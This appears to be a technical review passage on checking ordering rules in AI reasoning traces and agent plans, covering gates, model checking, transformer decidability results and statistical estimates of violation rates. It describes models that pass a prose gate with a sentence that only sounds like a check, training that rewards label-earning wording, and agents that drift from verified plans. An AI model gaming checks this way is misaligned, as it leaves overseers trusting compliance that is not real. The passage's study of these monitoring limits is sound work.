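Nested loops remained a problem. Accuracy stayed at zero on a procedure that combines them with a choice of tool at each turn. On a smaller nested-loop task, training reduced the number of correct answers from six out of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez say the original model passed with very short traces that never ran the loops, but this doesn't explain how it got six answers right.

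It is also unclear how much the ordering rules contributed to the gains, because half of the reward came from correct answers and closeness to the correct sequence. Elkoussy and Perez don't report results for a model trained on accuracy alone, which would have been a useful comparison. Rewarding compliance alone would be risky because, as they note, a model could raise its score with nearly empty traces. Compliance averaged 0.775 after training, so a gate would still have many violations to catch.

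### Holding back an answer in prose

All of these results come from agents that call tools or act in simulated worlds. A gate for written reasoning could hold back the answer until some step has the label "check". Suppose the model solving Mia's problem derives 9 dollars at step 2 and then writes, "Mia pays 9 dollars." The gate deletes that sentence and makes the model generate another step. The model writes, "Let me check: 3 packs at 3 dollars each is 9 dollars, so that looks right." The labelling function assigns this step the label "check", so the gate opens and the model answers 9 dollars. The trace is now setup, derive, check, answer, which satisfies the rule, but the answer is still wrong because 3 packs leave Mia four pens short.

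When a gate requires a tool call, the easiest way to pass is usually to make the call, which at least returns a real result. But when the gate applies to prose, the model can pass most easily by writing a sentence that sounds like a check, which may add no new information. *First Try Matters* found that later reasoning mostly confirms the first answer, which suggests that this would happen often. Training could make the problem worse if the reward depends on the label, because the model can learn whatever wording gets the label.

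Deleting the early answer is still better than only hiding it from the user, because a hidden "Mia pays 9 dollars" would remain in the model's text and could influence the check that follows. But the 9 dollars from step 2 stays in the text either way.

A stricter gate could require the check to be a tool call. The model would have to run a short program that works out the price from the number of pens, and the gate would release the answer only if it matched the program's result. This removes the need to judge whether a sentence is really a check. But the model still writes the program, and one that rounds 40 ÷ 12 down to 3 would also return 9 dollars, so the gate would release that answer.

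## Checking every output a model could produce

A gate keeps individual runs from breaking a rule. To be sure that a model would obey the rule without a gate, one would have to show that no output it can produce breaks the rule. But a language model that samples its tokens in the ordinary way can break almost any rule, however well its developers trained it.

### Why sampling can break almost any rule

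At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores x₁, …, xₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

Since e^x is positive for every x, every token has some probability at every position. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. One such text is "Mia pays 9 dollars" followed by the token that ends the response, which breaks the rule "no answer before a check". Training can make this text extremely unlikely. If it has ten tokens and each has a probability of one in a million, the whole text has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. But it remains possible, as does any other text that breaks a rule. (A computer rounds the very smallest probabilities to zero, which excludes some texts, but nobody chooses which ones.)

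Checking every possible output makes more sense with some decoding methods than with ordinary sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so each prompt has exactly one output, and the question is whether any prompt leads to a violation. Truncated sampling keeps only the few most likely tokens at each position and gives the others zero probability. Constrained decoding, which some gates use, removes the tokens that would break the rule, so the guarantee comes from the constraint and not from the model. With ordinary sampling, one can still ask how probable a violation is.

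A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens, far too many to try even with greedy decoding. For a single prompt, truncation helps only when the continuations are short. If the software keeps three tokens at each position, a prompt has about 3.5 billion continuations of 20 tokens, but more than 10³⁸ of 80 tokens, which is about the length of Mia's solution.

### Exact probabilities for a few tokens

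For very short texts, a program can check every case that remains after truncation. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) treat text generation as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. Each state is the text so far, and each move adds a token. They write their questions in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probability bounds to CTL (*Refusal Is Not Robustness*, 2026). For example, P≤0.01[F bad] means that the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 1%. An ordering rule fits this form because each state contains all the text so far, which shows whether an answer has appeared without an earlier check.

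The tool LLMCHECKER starts from one given text. At each state, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or until it has k of them. It assigns the combined probability of all other tokens to a single dead-end state. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of reaching a bad state in this reduced chain.

In the largest test, Mistral-7B generated five tokens after the text "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The chain had about 260,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. The probability that the text came to favour male terms was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for female terms.

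These are lower bounds on what the model does, because the tool never explores the dead ends. If each position keeps only 80% of the probability, five positions keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Up to 67% of the model's behaviour then falls outside the result, or more where the limit of 15 tokens takes effect first. A probability of zero means only that none of the retained texts is bad. For Gemma-7B, the tool found a probability of zero after exploring 94 states, but Gross and colleagues note that this model wrote nothing useful after the opening words, so it satisfied the property vacuously.

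The discarded tokens may not matter much in practice. In a test with two new tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 changed the result for Gemma-2B only from 0.4% to 0.5%, although the number of states grew from 499 to 9,637. The main obstacle is length, because the tests covered only two to ten tokens. Most single reasoning steps are longer than that, and a rule about order involves several steps.

### How attention can follow an LTL rule

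We can prove something about every text a model could produce, without listing them, if we can analyze the network's calculation. Most language models are transformers, which pass information between positions in the text through attention. For each position, the network scores other positions by relevance and takes a weighted average of their contents. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights, so every scored position contributes at least a little.

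Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, study a simplified transformer with these properties:

- Attention is hard, which means that each position takes its information from the single position with the highest score. If several positions tie, it uses the leftmost or the rightmost.
- Masking is strict. Each position can use only the positions on one side of it, and never itself.
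- There are no position embeddings, the numbers that tell a real transformer where in the text each token stands.
- The transformer reads a whole string and either accepts or rejects it.

They prove that these transformers and LTL can express the same rules. For every LTL formula, some transformer of this kind accepts exactly the strings that satisfy it, and every such transformer has an equivalent formula.

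The proof uses a small programming language, B-RASP, whose attention operation has four parts: the positions to consider, a condition they must meet, what to report about the chosen position, and what to report if no position qualifies. One such operation does most of the work for the re-check rule, which forbids an answer between a revision and the next check:

clear(i) := ▶ⱼ [ j < i, check(j) ∨ revise(j) ] check(j) : 1

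At step i, this picks the latest earlier step j that is a check or a revision. The triangle pointing right stands for the rightmost match. The result is 1 if that step is a check and 0 if it is a revision. If there is no such step, the result is 1 because there is no unchecked revision.

| | 1 setup | 2 derive | 3 check | 4 revise | 5 derive | 6 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step that attention picks | none | none | none | 3 | 4 | 4 |
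| clear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An answer breaks the rule if clear is 0 at that step, as it is at step 6. A second attention operation searches for such an answer and rejects the trace if it finds one. If the model had checked its work after step 5, attention at the answer would have selected that check, and the trace would have passed.

If each step has one label, clear is 0 at step i exactly when the formula Y((¬check) S revise) is true there, meaning that no check has occurred between some earlier revision and step i. The value of clear also gives the state of the rule's automaton, "clear" or "pending", just before the monitor reads step i.

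Because the two formalisms are equivalent and LTL can't require an even number of toggles, these transformers can't recognise traces with an even number of toggles. What they can check also depends on the details of the simplification. Without strict masking, such a transformer can't distinguish a repeated symbol from a single one, so it couldn't check "never two answers in a row". Position embeddings let it check additional rules that depend on a step's position, such as whether its number is odd or even.

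The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) consider B-RASP a poor model of real transformers because of evidence that transformers can't reliably learn the flip-flop language. In this language, the last non-filler symbol must be of a particular kind. The operation above has the same form, because it depends on whether the last check or revision was a check. A trained network might therefore follow the re-check rule on short traces and lose track on longer ones.

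### What a general proof would cost

For the simplified transformers, one proof method always works in principle. It translates the transformer into a formula T and looks for a string that satisfies T but violates the rule. If no such string exists, every string the transformer accepts obeys the rule. Lin and Barcelo (2025) conclude in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that verifying such transformers is decidable, meaning that some program always finishes with the right answer.

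However, the program may take too long to finish in practice. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows how to translate a transformer into a formula that is at most exponentially larger, whereas the best earlier method could make it doubly exponentially larger. The paper also proves that deciding whether a transformer accepts any string at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same strings is equally hard.

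Checking every output is difficult because the shortest string that a small transformer accepts can be very long. For example, a string can be made of numbered blocks, such as 0000a#0001b#0010a#. At each #, the transformer uses attention to find the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. With N binary digits, a complete string must have 2ᴺ blocks. Bergsträßer and colleagues arrange such strings in rows. Attention can find the block directly above, because it is the latest earlier block with the same number. This lets the transformer check that each row follows correctly from the one before. The rows can then record the memory of a machine as it counts to 2 to the power of 2ᴺ, which is about 18 billion billion for N = 6. The shortest string that the transformer accepts is at least this long, so testing only short strings would wrongly suggest that it accepts nothing.

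Some transformers can't count this high. If attention looks left and always picks the first match instead of the latest, the problem drops to NEXPTIME, the class of problems where checking a proposed solution takes at most exponential time. The operation for the re-check rule needs the latest match, so it doesn't qualify. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for other kinds of transformer that can't encode such large counters.

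Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked the same question about other kinds. The table combines the results:

| Kind of transformer | Deciding whether it accepts any input |
|---|---|
| Hard attention, strict masking, no position embeddings | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |
| Fixed number of bits for every value | Decidable, at least as hard as anything in NEXPTIME |
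| Any of the kinds studied, with a limit on input length | Decidable, but still hard |
| Attention that averages over ties, with position embeddings that can encode sums | Undecidable |
| The same, with precision that grows slowly with the input | Undecidable |

A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every instance of it. Even when checking a class of transformers is undecidable, individual transformers in that class may have simple proofs. The undecidable cases also don't describe any model in actual use, because real computers store each value in a fixed number of bits. For models in use, the obstacle is the amount of computation required, since even small language models have hundreds of millions of parameters.

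When a computer using fixed precision rounds after every addition, the sum can depend on the order of the additions. Bergsträßer and colleagues therefore state their result for one fixed order. A proof about a model could no longer hold on hardware that adds in a different order, because a tiny difference in a sum can change which token is most likely.

Ordinary feed-forward networks, which take a fixed number of inputs, have practical tools and a yearly competition for verification, whereas Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as "largely out of reach".

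Recurrent networks, an older design, read a sequence one item at a time and use a fixed-length list of numbers as memory. With D numbers of k bits each, such a network is a finite automaton with at most 2^(kD) states. Verification is therefore decidable, but 100 numbers of 16 bits already allow about 10⁴⁸¹ states. With unlimited precision, verification is undecidable, and *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) covers this result.

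Bollig also discusses networks that control other systems. A typical requirement for these networks is that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls below it again. STL can express this kind of rule. To check the rule over a fixed number of time steps, one can copy the recurrent network once for each step and treat the result as a feed-forward network. The rule then becomes a condition on a fixed set of numbers. Existing tools can check that condition if the network is small enough, but the proof covers only the chosen number of steps.

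### From judging a text to writing one

Most of these theorems are about transformers that accept or reject a finished string. A language model instead writes text one token at a time. Yang and colleagues say that their results adapt easily to the choice of a single next token, but a response consists of hundreds or thousands of such choices, each of which affects the later ones.

This loop can make verification much harder. Lin and Barcelo point out that transformers that read their own output are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can, using the text they have written as memory. Suppose a model simulates a program line by line in its reasoning and gives an unchecked answer only if the program finishes. Deciding whether the model ever breaks the rule "no answer before a check" would then require deciding whether the program ever finishes, which no method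 can do for every program.

The known proofs of Turing-completeness rely on stronger transformers than the simplified ones Yang and colleagues study. For the simplified ones, whether greedy decoding can break a rule is decidable if each position attends only to earlier positions. An LTL formula can describe how each next token depends on the text before it, and a larger formula can require every token after the prompt to be the one the transformer would choose. Given enough time, a program can always determine whether any text satisfies this larger formula and breaks the rule.

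Even then, the proof would be about tokens, while the rules are about labels. If a language model assigns the labels, a proof about every output would also have to cover that model.

Nobody seems to have proved that an ordering rule holds for every output a full-size language model could produce. The completed proofs are about smaller objects.

### Programs that stand in for a transformer

Jiang and colleagues verify programs in C-RASP, a language that counts. In C-RASP, #check is the number of checks so far, including the current step. Two lines are enough for the rule "no answer before a check":

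early := answer ∧ (#check = 0)

ok := (#early = 0)

In Mia's trace, #check is 1 from step 3 on, so the answer at step 6 is not early and the program accepts the trace.

Experiments suggest that C-RASP matches what transformers can learn from short strings and apply to longer ones. C-RASP can't express the flip-flop language, so it probably can't express the re-check rule either. This limit is a drawback for verifying that rule, but it makes C-RASP a more realistic model of trained transformers than B-RASP.

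To verify a program, Jiang and colleagues translate it into Lustre, a language for embedded control software. In Lustre, a count is its previous value, plus one if the condition holds. The model checker Kind2 then tries to prove that a statement holds at every position of every possible input. It can do this by induction, showing that the statement holds at the start and that each step preserves it, so the proof covers strings of every length without listing them. If the statement is false, Kind2 returns a string that violates it.

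Kind2 can be used to prove that one C-RASP program accepts only strings that a second program also accepts. If the second program expresses a rule, the proof shows that every string the first accepts obeys that rule. C-RASP verification is undecidable in general, so Kind2 may never finish on some programs.

Jiang and colleagues used these proofs in two applications on 18 benchmark languages, with a limit of 300 seconds. The first searched for a smaller program equivalent to a given one, and Kind2 had to confirm the equivalence. It succeeded for 15 languages, with Kind2 taking 10 to 91 seconds for each. The second had to learn a program from labelled examples while staying within a given rule, and it succeeded for 11 languages. Each time a proof failed, the search used the string Kind2 returned as a new example.

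These proofs cover the C-RASP programs but not any neural network. The software built the programs directly from examples, and Jiang and colleagues know of no practical way to extract one from a trained transformer. A proof would apply to a network only if someone also showed that the network always gives the same output as the program. The method doesn't handle a model that reads its own written reasoning, which Jiang and colleagues leave to future work.

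### Proving things about a plan

Some agents write a plan before they act, and a plan is far smaller than the model that wrote it. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models translate plans from English into the input language of the model checker NuSMV. Each translation lists the facts that can be true or false, the starting situation, and the conditions and effects of each action. They checked each plan against the rule F goal, which requires the plan to reach its goal eventually. They also had the same language models judge the plans directly, for comparison.

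| Method | Accuracy | Plans without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with model checking | 95.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 alone | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with model checking | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 80.4% | 0% |

The accuracy figures leave out plans without a verdict. If those counted as mistakes, GPT-5 with model checking would drop to about 89%. It also took three times as long as GPT-5 alone. The formal method made the verdicts worse because the translation introduced errors. Ramani and colleagues found that some translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. A proof from NuSMV covers the translation, and it covers the plan only if the language model translated it correctly. The model checker also had little to check, because a fixed list of actions from a known starting point has only one run.

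CaMeLoT (Nikolaou and colleagues, September 2026) avoids the unreliable translation. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes its plan as a short program in restricted Python. Ordinary software turns this program into a finite set of states, with a branch for every "if". At each loop, this model of the plan can either repeat or exit, so a proof covers any number of repetitions. This causes some false alarms. For example, if an agent gets approval inside a loop that always runs at least once, the model of the plan may still contain a path that skips the loop, and CaMeLoT would reject a safe plan.

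The model checker nuXmv then tests every path against rules in CTL, although Nikolaou and colleagues say that a linear logic would have been enough for their examples. When a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes it to the language model and asks for a better plan. This happens before the agent calls any tool, so no actions need to be undone.

In one test, an agent that handled security alerts and could cut a computer off from the network had to follow seven rules. For example, it had to confirm which computer was affected before isolating it, and it had to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opened. The researchers wrote seven unsafe versions of a safe plan, each meant to break a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which checks one call at a time, caught one. The test shows that the checker works, but it doesn't measure how often agents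 write such plans. In a smaller test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four unsafe plans in response to requests designed to produce them, and CaMeLoT caught all four.

A plan doesn't contain the values that tools will return, so CaMeLoT can't check rules that depend on those values. It fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for the AgentDojo tasks. CaMeL still has to check the other six, which depend on facts that become known only during the run.

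*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) can reason about some of these values in advance. It gives every tool a contract that states what the tool needs and what it will return. In the paper's example, a plan for cancelling a flight looks up the reservation, works out how many hours ago the customer booked, and cancels if the number is at most 24. The verifier, Dafny, treats the number of hours as an unknown and considers both cases. It also keeps a numbered log of the calls on each path, so it can check whether one call came before another by comparing their numbers. The airline's policy requires a check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The path to the cancellation contains no such check, so Soteria rejects the plan.

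*Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that exhaustive model checking becomes intractable as plans and their vocabularies grow. Soteria limits this problem by verifying standard procedures, such as refunds, separately. A larger plan can then use a procedure like a single tool, relying only on its contract.

A proof about a plan applies to a run only if the agent follows the plan. In Soteria, a language model carries out the plan and may depart from it. Some plans also fail to pass every check within the allowed number of attempts, and Soteria then uses the best one it has. He and colleagues therefore add a gate that tests each call. No run broke a rule in 207 tasks with each of four models, as the gate is designed to ensure. The benefit of planning was in task completion, where Soteria beat the best competing method by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Soteria also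 has a strict mode that permits only the calls in the plan.

CaMeL avoids this problem because ordinary software executes the plan's code line by line. With written reasoning, a plan can list the steps as derive, check and then answer, but the model writes those steps itself and may write the answer first.

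## Estimating how often a rule is broken

Anyone who can run a model can estimate how often it breaks an ordering rule, even without a proof that it always obeys the rule. The tester chooses a distribution of prompts, such as last month's customer requests, and fixes everything else that affects the output: the model version, its instructions and tools, and decoding settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The model then produces one independent trace for each randomly drawn prompt. A monitor checks the traces, and the tester reports the share that break the rule, with a confidence interval.

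It is best to let every run finish. For systems that run forever, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that cutting all runs at the same length gives an estimate with no known level of confidence. A language model's traces normally end on their own, so only traces cut off by a length limit cause this problem, and the tester can report them separately.

### How many traces it takes

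If 12 of 1,000 traces break the rule, the estimated rate is 1.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.7% to 2.1%. The Wilson interval is a standard formula that still works when violations are few. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses it with 400 randomised scenarios per domain.

If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n traces all follow the rule is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a tester who finds no violations in 1,000 traces can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. In general, the limit is about 3/n. The hospital with 200 clean runs can conclude that its rate is below about 1.5%. If TRAC samples ten continuations to forecast a violation and finds none, the risk could still be as high as 26%.

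| To show that the rate is below | Clean traces needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 |

A plan that allows for one violation needs about 4.7 million traces for the last row. The tester has to choose the number of traces in advance, because sampling until the limit looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

Generating three million traces takes a long time when each one requires a call to a language model. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), 20 runs of a population simulation took 2 seconds with ordinary code and 8,917 seconds when a language model controlled one member of the population, or about 7.3 seconds per call to the model. At that speed, three million traces of a single call each would take more than eight months on one machine.

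The formula also assumes that the traces are independent. If a tester draws 50 prompts and runs each 20 times, the 1,000 traces may contain little more information than 50, because a prompt that causes one violation will often cause others. In the worst case, 1,000 clean traces would show only that the rate is below 5.8%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by computing its intervals from resampled scientific papers rather than resampled comparisons between their reviews. A tester can resample whole prompts in the same way, or use each prompt only once.

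### Correcting for labelling errors

If a language model labels the steps, the monitor will sometimes give the wrong verdict. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how this biases a measured rate. Here, sensitivity (Se) is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of compliant traces that it passes. If the true violation rate is θ, the monitor will on average flag a share

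p = θ · Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

If 1% of traces break the rule, a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 correctly flags 0.9% of all traces and wrongly flags another 1.98%. The flagged rate is therefore 2.88%, almost three times the true rate. With these error rates, the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below about 17% and too low when it is above that.

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

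θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1%. Both error rates must be for verdicts on whole traces, since a labeller's accuracy on single steps is a different number.

When violations are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. Assuming a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.98 would give a corrected rate of 2.1%, and assuming 0.97 would give one slightly below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem when it estimated a specificity from only three examples, and three of four corrected rates came out negative.

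The interval therefore has to account for the uncertainty in the error rates, and Lee and colleagues give a formula that does this. Suppose that, in the example above, the tester has 10,000 automatically labelled traces and measures the error rates on 1,000 compliant traces and 100 violations labelled by hand. The 95% interval still runs from zero to about 2%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so hand-labelling more compliant traces would narrow the interval far more than adding another 10,000 automatic verdicts.

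A labeller can also miss violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model judging multi-turn transaction agents had a sensitivity (recall) of about 0.2. It concludes that without human labels, a reported rate of 0% from such a judge can't put any upper limit on the true rate. If human labels establish that the sensitivity is 0.2, the limit is five times what it would be for a labeller that misses nothing. With no flags in a thousand traces, it would be about 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

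### Markov chains built from traces

Counting violations uses only the verdict on each trace. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) also uses the steps within each trace. It describes each moment of a run by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state, and the recorded traces show how often one state follows another. These frequencies give the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. In the paper's kitchen example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, so this move has an estimated probability of about 17%. A model checker then computes, for each state, the probability that a run continuing from there never reaches an unsafe state. ProbGuard looks up this probability at every step and intervenes when it falls below a threshold.

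A Markov chain can be used to estimate rates too low to observe directly. If an agent can break a rule only by skipping two safeguards, and it skips each 1% of the time, multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%. A few thousand traces are enough to estimate the separate rates, but showing directly that the combined rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. The multiplication is correct only if skipping one safeguard doesn't make the agent more likely to skip the other.

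This is an instance of the Markov assumption that the future depends only on the current state. It can fail badly for rules about order. Suppose every trace goes setup, derive, check, derive, answer, and the states are just the labels. Half of all derivations lead to a check and half to an answer, so the chain predicts that half of all traces will go setup, derive, answer and break the rule "no answer before a check", although no actual trace does. Adding the monitor's state (here, whether a check has occurred) to each state of the chain lowers the prediction to zero. Wang and Wei do something similar for traffic rules with deadlines by adding a countdown to each state.

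If the assumption holds and there are enough traces, the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. That margin is wide for rare violations. Wang and Wei calculate that this guarantee requires 530 to 100,000 traces for their household agents, and that a weaker version requires 185 to 1,016 for their driving tests. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover their experiments, which used 30 traces for each task or driving scenario.

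With so few traces, the household chains also can't produce a probability near zero, because Wang and Wei add one imaginary observation of every permitted move to avoid treating unseen moves as impossible. If a state was visited 30 times and has three permitted moves, one of them unsafe but never taken, the estimated chance of the unsafe move is still 1 in 33.

The experiments measured how useful the warnings were. The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini:

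| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run if the chance of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the 0.5 threshold, warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it. In the driving tests, which didn't involve a language model, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but at a threshold that also raised an alarm on every safe trace. At thresholds with no false alarms, it predicted them at most 15.8 seconds ahead. Neither set of tests shows that the probabilities were accurate enough to report as violation rates. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no other study of probabilistic safety among the work it reviewed.

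Gross and colleagues build chains from a model's most likely tokens. These chains have no sampling error, but each covers only one prompt and a few tokens, and leaves out less likely texts. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* compared similar calculations with the share of harmful responses in 100 samples per prompt and found rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73. This makes the calculations useful for finding risky prompts, but not for stating the rate of harmful responses.

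### Conformal bounds on robustness

For STL rules, one can also forecast the final robustness score during a run. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) does this with conformal prediction, which uses past forecasting errors to put a margin around a new forecast.

Suppose a model is halfway through a trace, and the rule is that confidence must always be at least 0.5. A separate program forecasts the remaining values, which gives a predicted robustness of 0.12. The tester has made the same kind of forecast for 99 earlier traces and sorted the errors, forecast minus actual, from smallest to largest. The 95th is 0.08. If the new trace comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list. There is therefore a 95% probability that the error is at most 0.08, in which case the final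 robustness is at least 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 and the trace satisfies the rule. If the forecast had been 0.05, the lower bound would have been −0.03, which is too low to conclude that the trace will satisfy the rule.

For k earlier traces and an allowed failure rate δ, the margin is the ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. The forecasts don't have to be good, because poor ones produce a wider margin. But a failure rate of 5% requires at least 19 earlier traces, and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

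The 95% applies to all runs, not to the runs that the method clears as safe. If the method clears only 10% of runs, half of those could break the rule and the failures would still make up only 5% of all runs. Anyone who relies on the method should therefore also measure how often the cleared runs fail.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars and on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above a minimum altitude for the next two seconds. For the F-16, they used 5,680 simulated flights to find the margin, aiming for a bound that would hold 95% of the time. The bound held in 96 of 100 new flights, and no flight that the method cleared broke the rule. The same mathematics would apply to confidence signals.

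### When the prompts or the model change

These guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the traces. Suppose a tester's prompts are 90% easy and 10% hard, and the model breaks the rule on 0.1% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones. The overall rate is 0.29%. If half of real users' prompts are hard, the same model's rate rises to 1.05%. Reporting separate rates for known types of prompt lets users recompute the overall rate for their own mix of prompts, but it doesn't help with types that the tester never included.

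Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, adapt the conformal method to such changes. Their version needs a limit on how far the new distribution is from the old one. This distance can be measured as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With a limit of 0.03, a guarantee with a 5% failure rate needs at least 49 earlier traces instead of 19. With a limit of 0.05 or more, the method can't give a useful bound at that failure rate, however many traces there are.

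By the same measure, a distance of only 0.03 could raise a violation rate from below one in a million to 3%. The distance is also hard to know in advance. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this and lets the user choose the distance.

An attacker chooses prompts rather than drawing them from the tester's distribution. If one prompt in a million always makes the model break the rule, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. An attacker can also succeed by repeating an ordinary prompt, because ordinary sampling gives almost every text some probability. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A test against attackers should report the highest rate of rule-breaking that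 a search for bad prompts found and how many attempts the search made. That rate is only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

An update replaces the model that the tester measured. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes language models as "continually updated", and Kekatos and colleagues note that military users receive updates on the vendor's schedule. Clean traces from the old version don't count towards a limit on the new version's violation rate, so claiming a rate below one in a million requires another three million clean traces after every update. The correction for labelling errors may need new data too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's measured error rates for a different model assumes that they stay the same. If the new version phrases its checks differently, the labeller may miss more of them,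 and the measured violation rate would rise even if the model obeyed the rule as often as before.

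## What a passing trace does and does not show

Even if a model obeys an ordering rule in every run checked, this does not show that its answers are right, that its steps are valid, or that it worked out each answer in the order it wrote the steps. Each of these conclusions needs separate evidence.

### Is the answer right?

The arithmetic tests that Elkoussy and Perez ran without a gate show that order and correctness can be only loosely connected. For every model, the rules about the overall order of the calls had the lowest pass rate.

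| Model | Order rules passed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1% | 32.5% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers were nearly always right, although it mostly did not follow the prescribed order. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the order best and had an overall compliance score of 0.874, but more than half of its answers were wrong.

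A score of 0.874 falls short of a full pass, though, and a single missing call can ruin the answer while breaking only a few rules. These rules come from a correct trace and also cover the number of calls and their exact arguments. Because the tools always return the same result for the same input, a run that satisfies every rule must have the right number in its tool results and can only go wrong in reporting it. Rules this detailed can therefore come much closer to guaranteeing a correct answer than a rule like "no answer before a check", but they require someone to know the correct procedure in advance.

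In another test, agents had to locate a function or class in one of 16 Python projects. They could list directories and read files. The rule required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in a tool result. Each model worked under an ordinary prompt and a strict one, which told it to answer only from what it had retrieved or refuse.

| Model | Prompt | Right, passes | Wrong, passes | Right, fails | Wrong, fails |
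|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | ordinary | 3.4% | 48.4% | 7.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | strict | 4.1% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | strict | 0.3% | 3.4% | 59.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | ordinary | 0.0% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | strict | 3.4% | 9.7% | 44.7% | 42.2% |

With the ordinary prompt, about half of Qwen3.5-9B's answers passed, but only one in fifteen of the passing answers was right. Qwen3.5-397B's answers were right half the time and never passed. The strict prompt made the two larger models pass more often, mostly because they refused more often. A refusal names nothing, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. Requiring the answer to name at least one function, class or file would stop refusals from passing this way.

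Elkoussy and Perez think the larger models answered from memory. Consistent with this, the share of correct answers under the ordinary prompt fell from 52% on popular projects to 24% on little-known ones, although the projects may also have differed in size and complexity.

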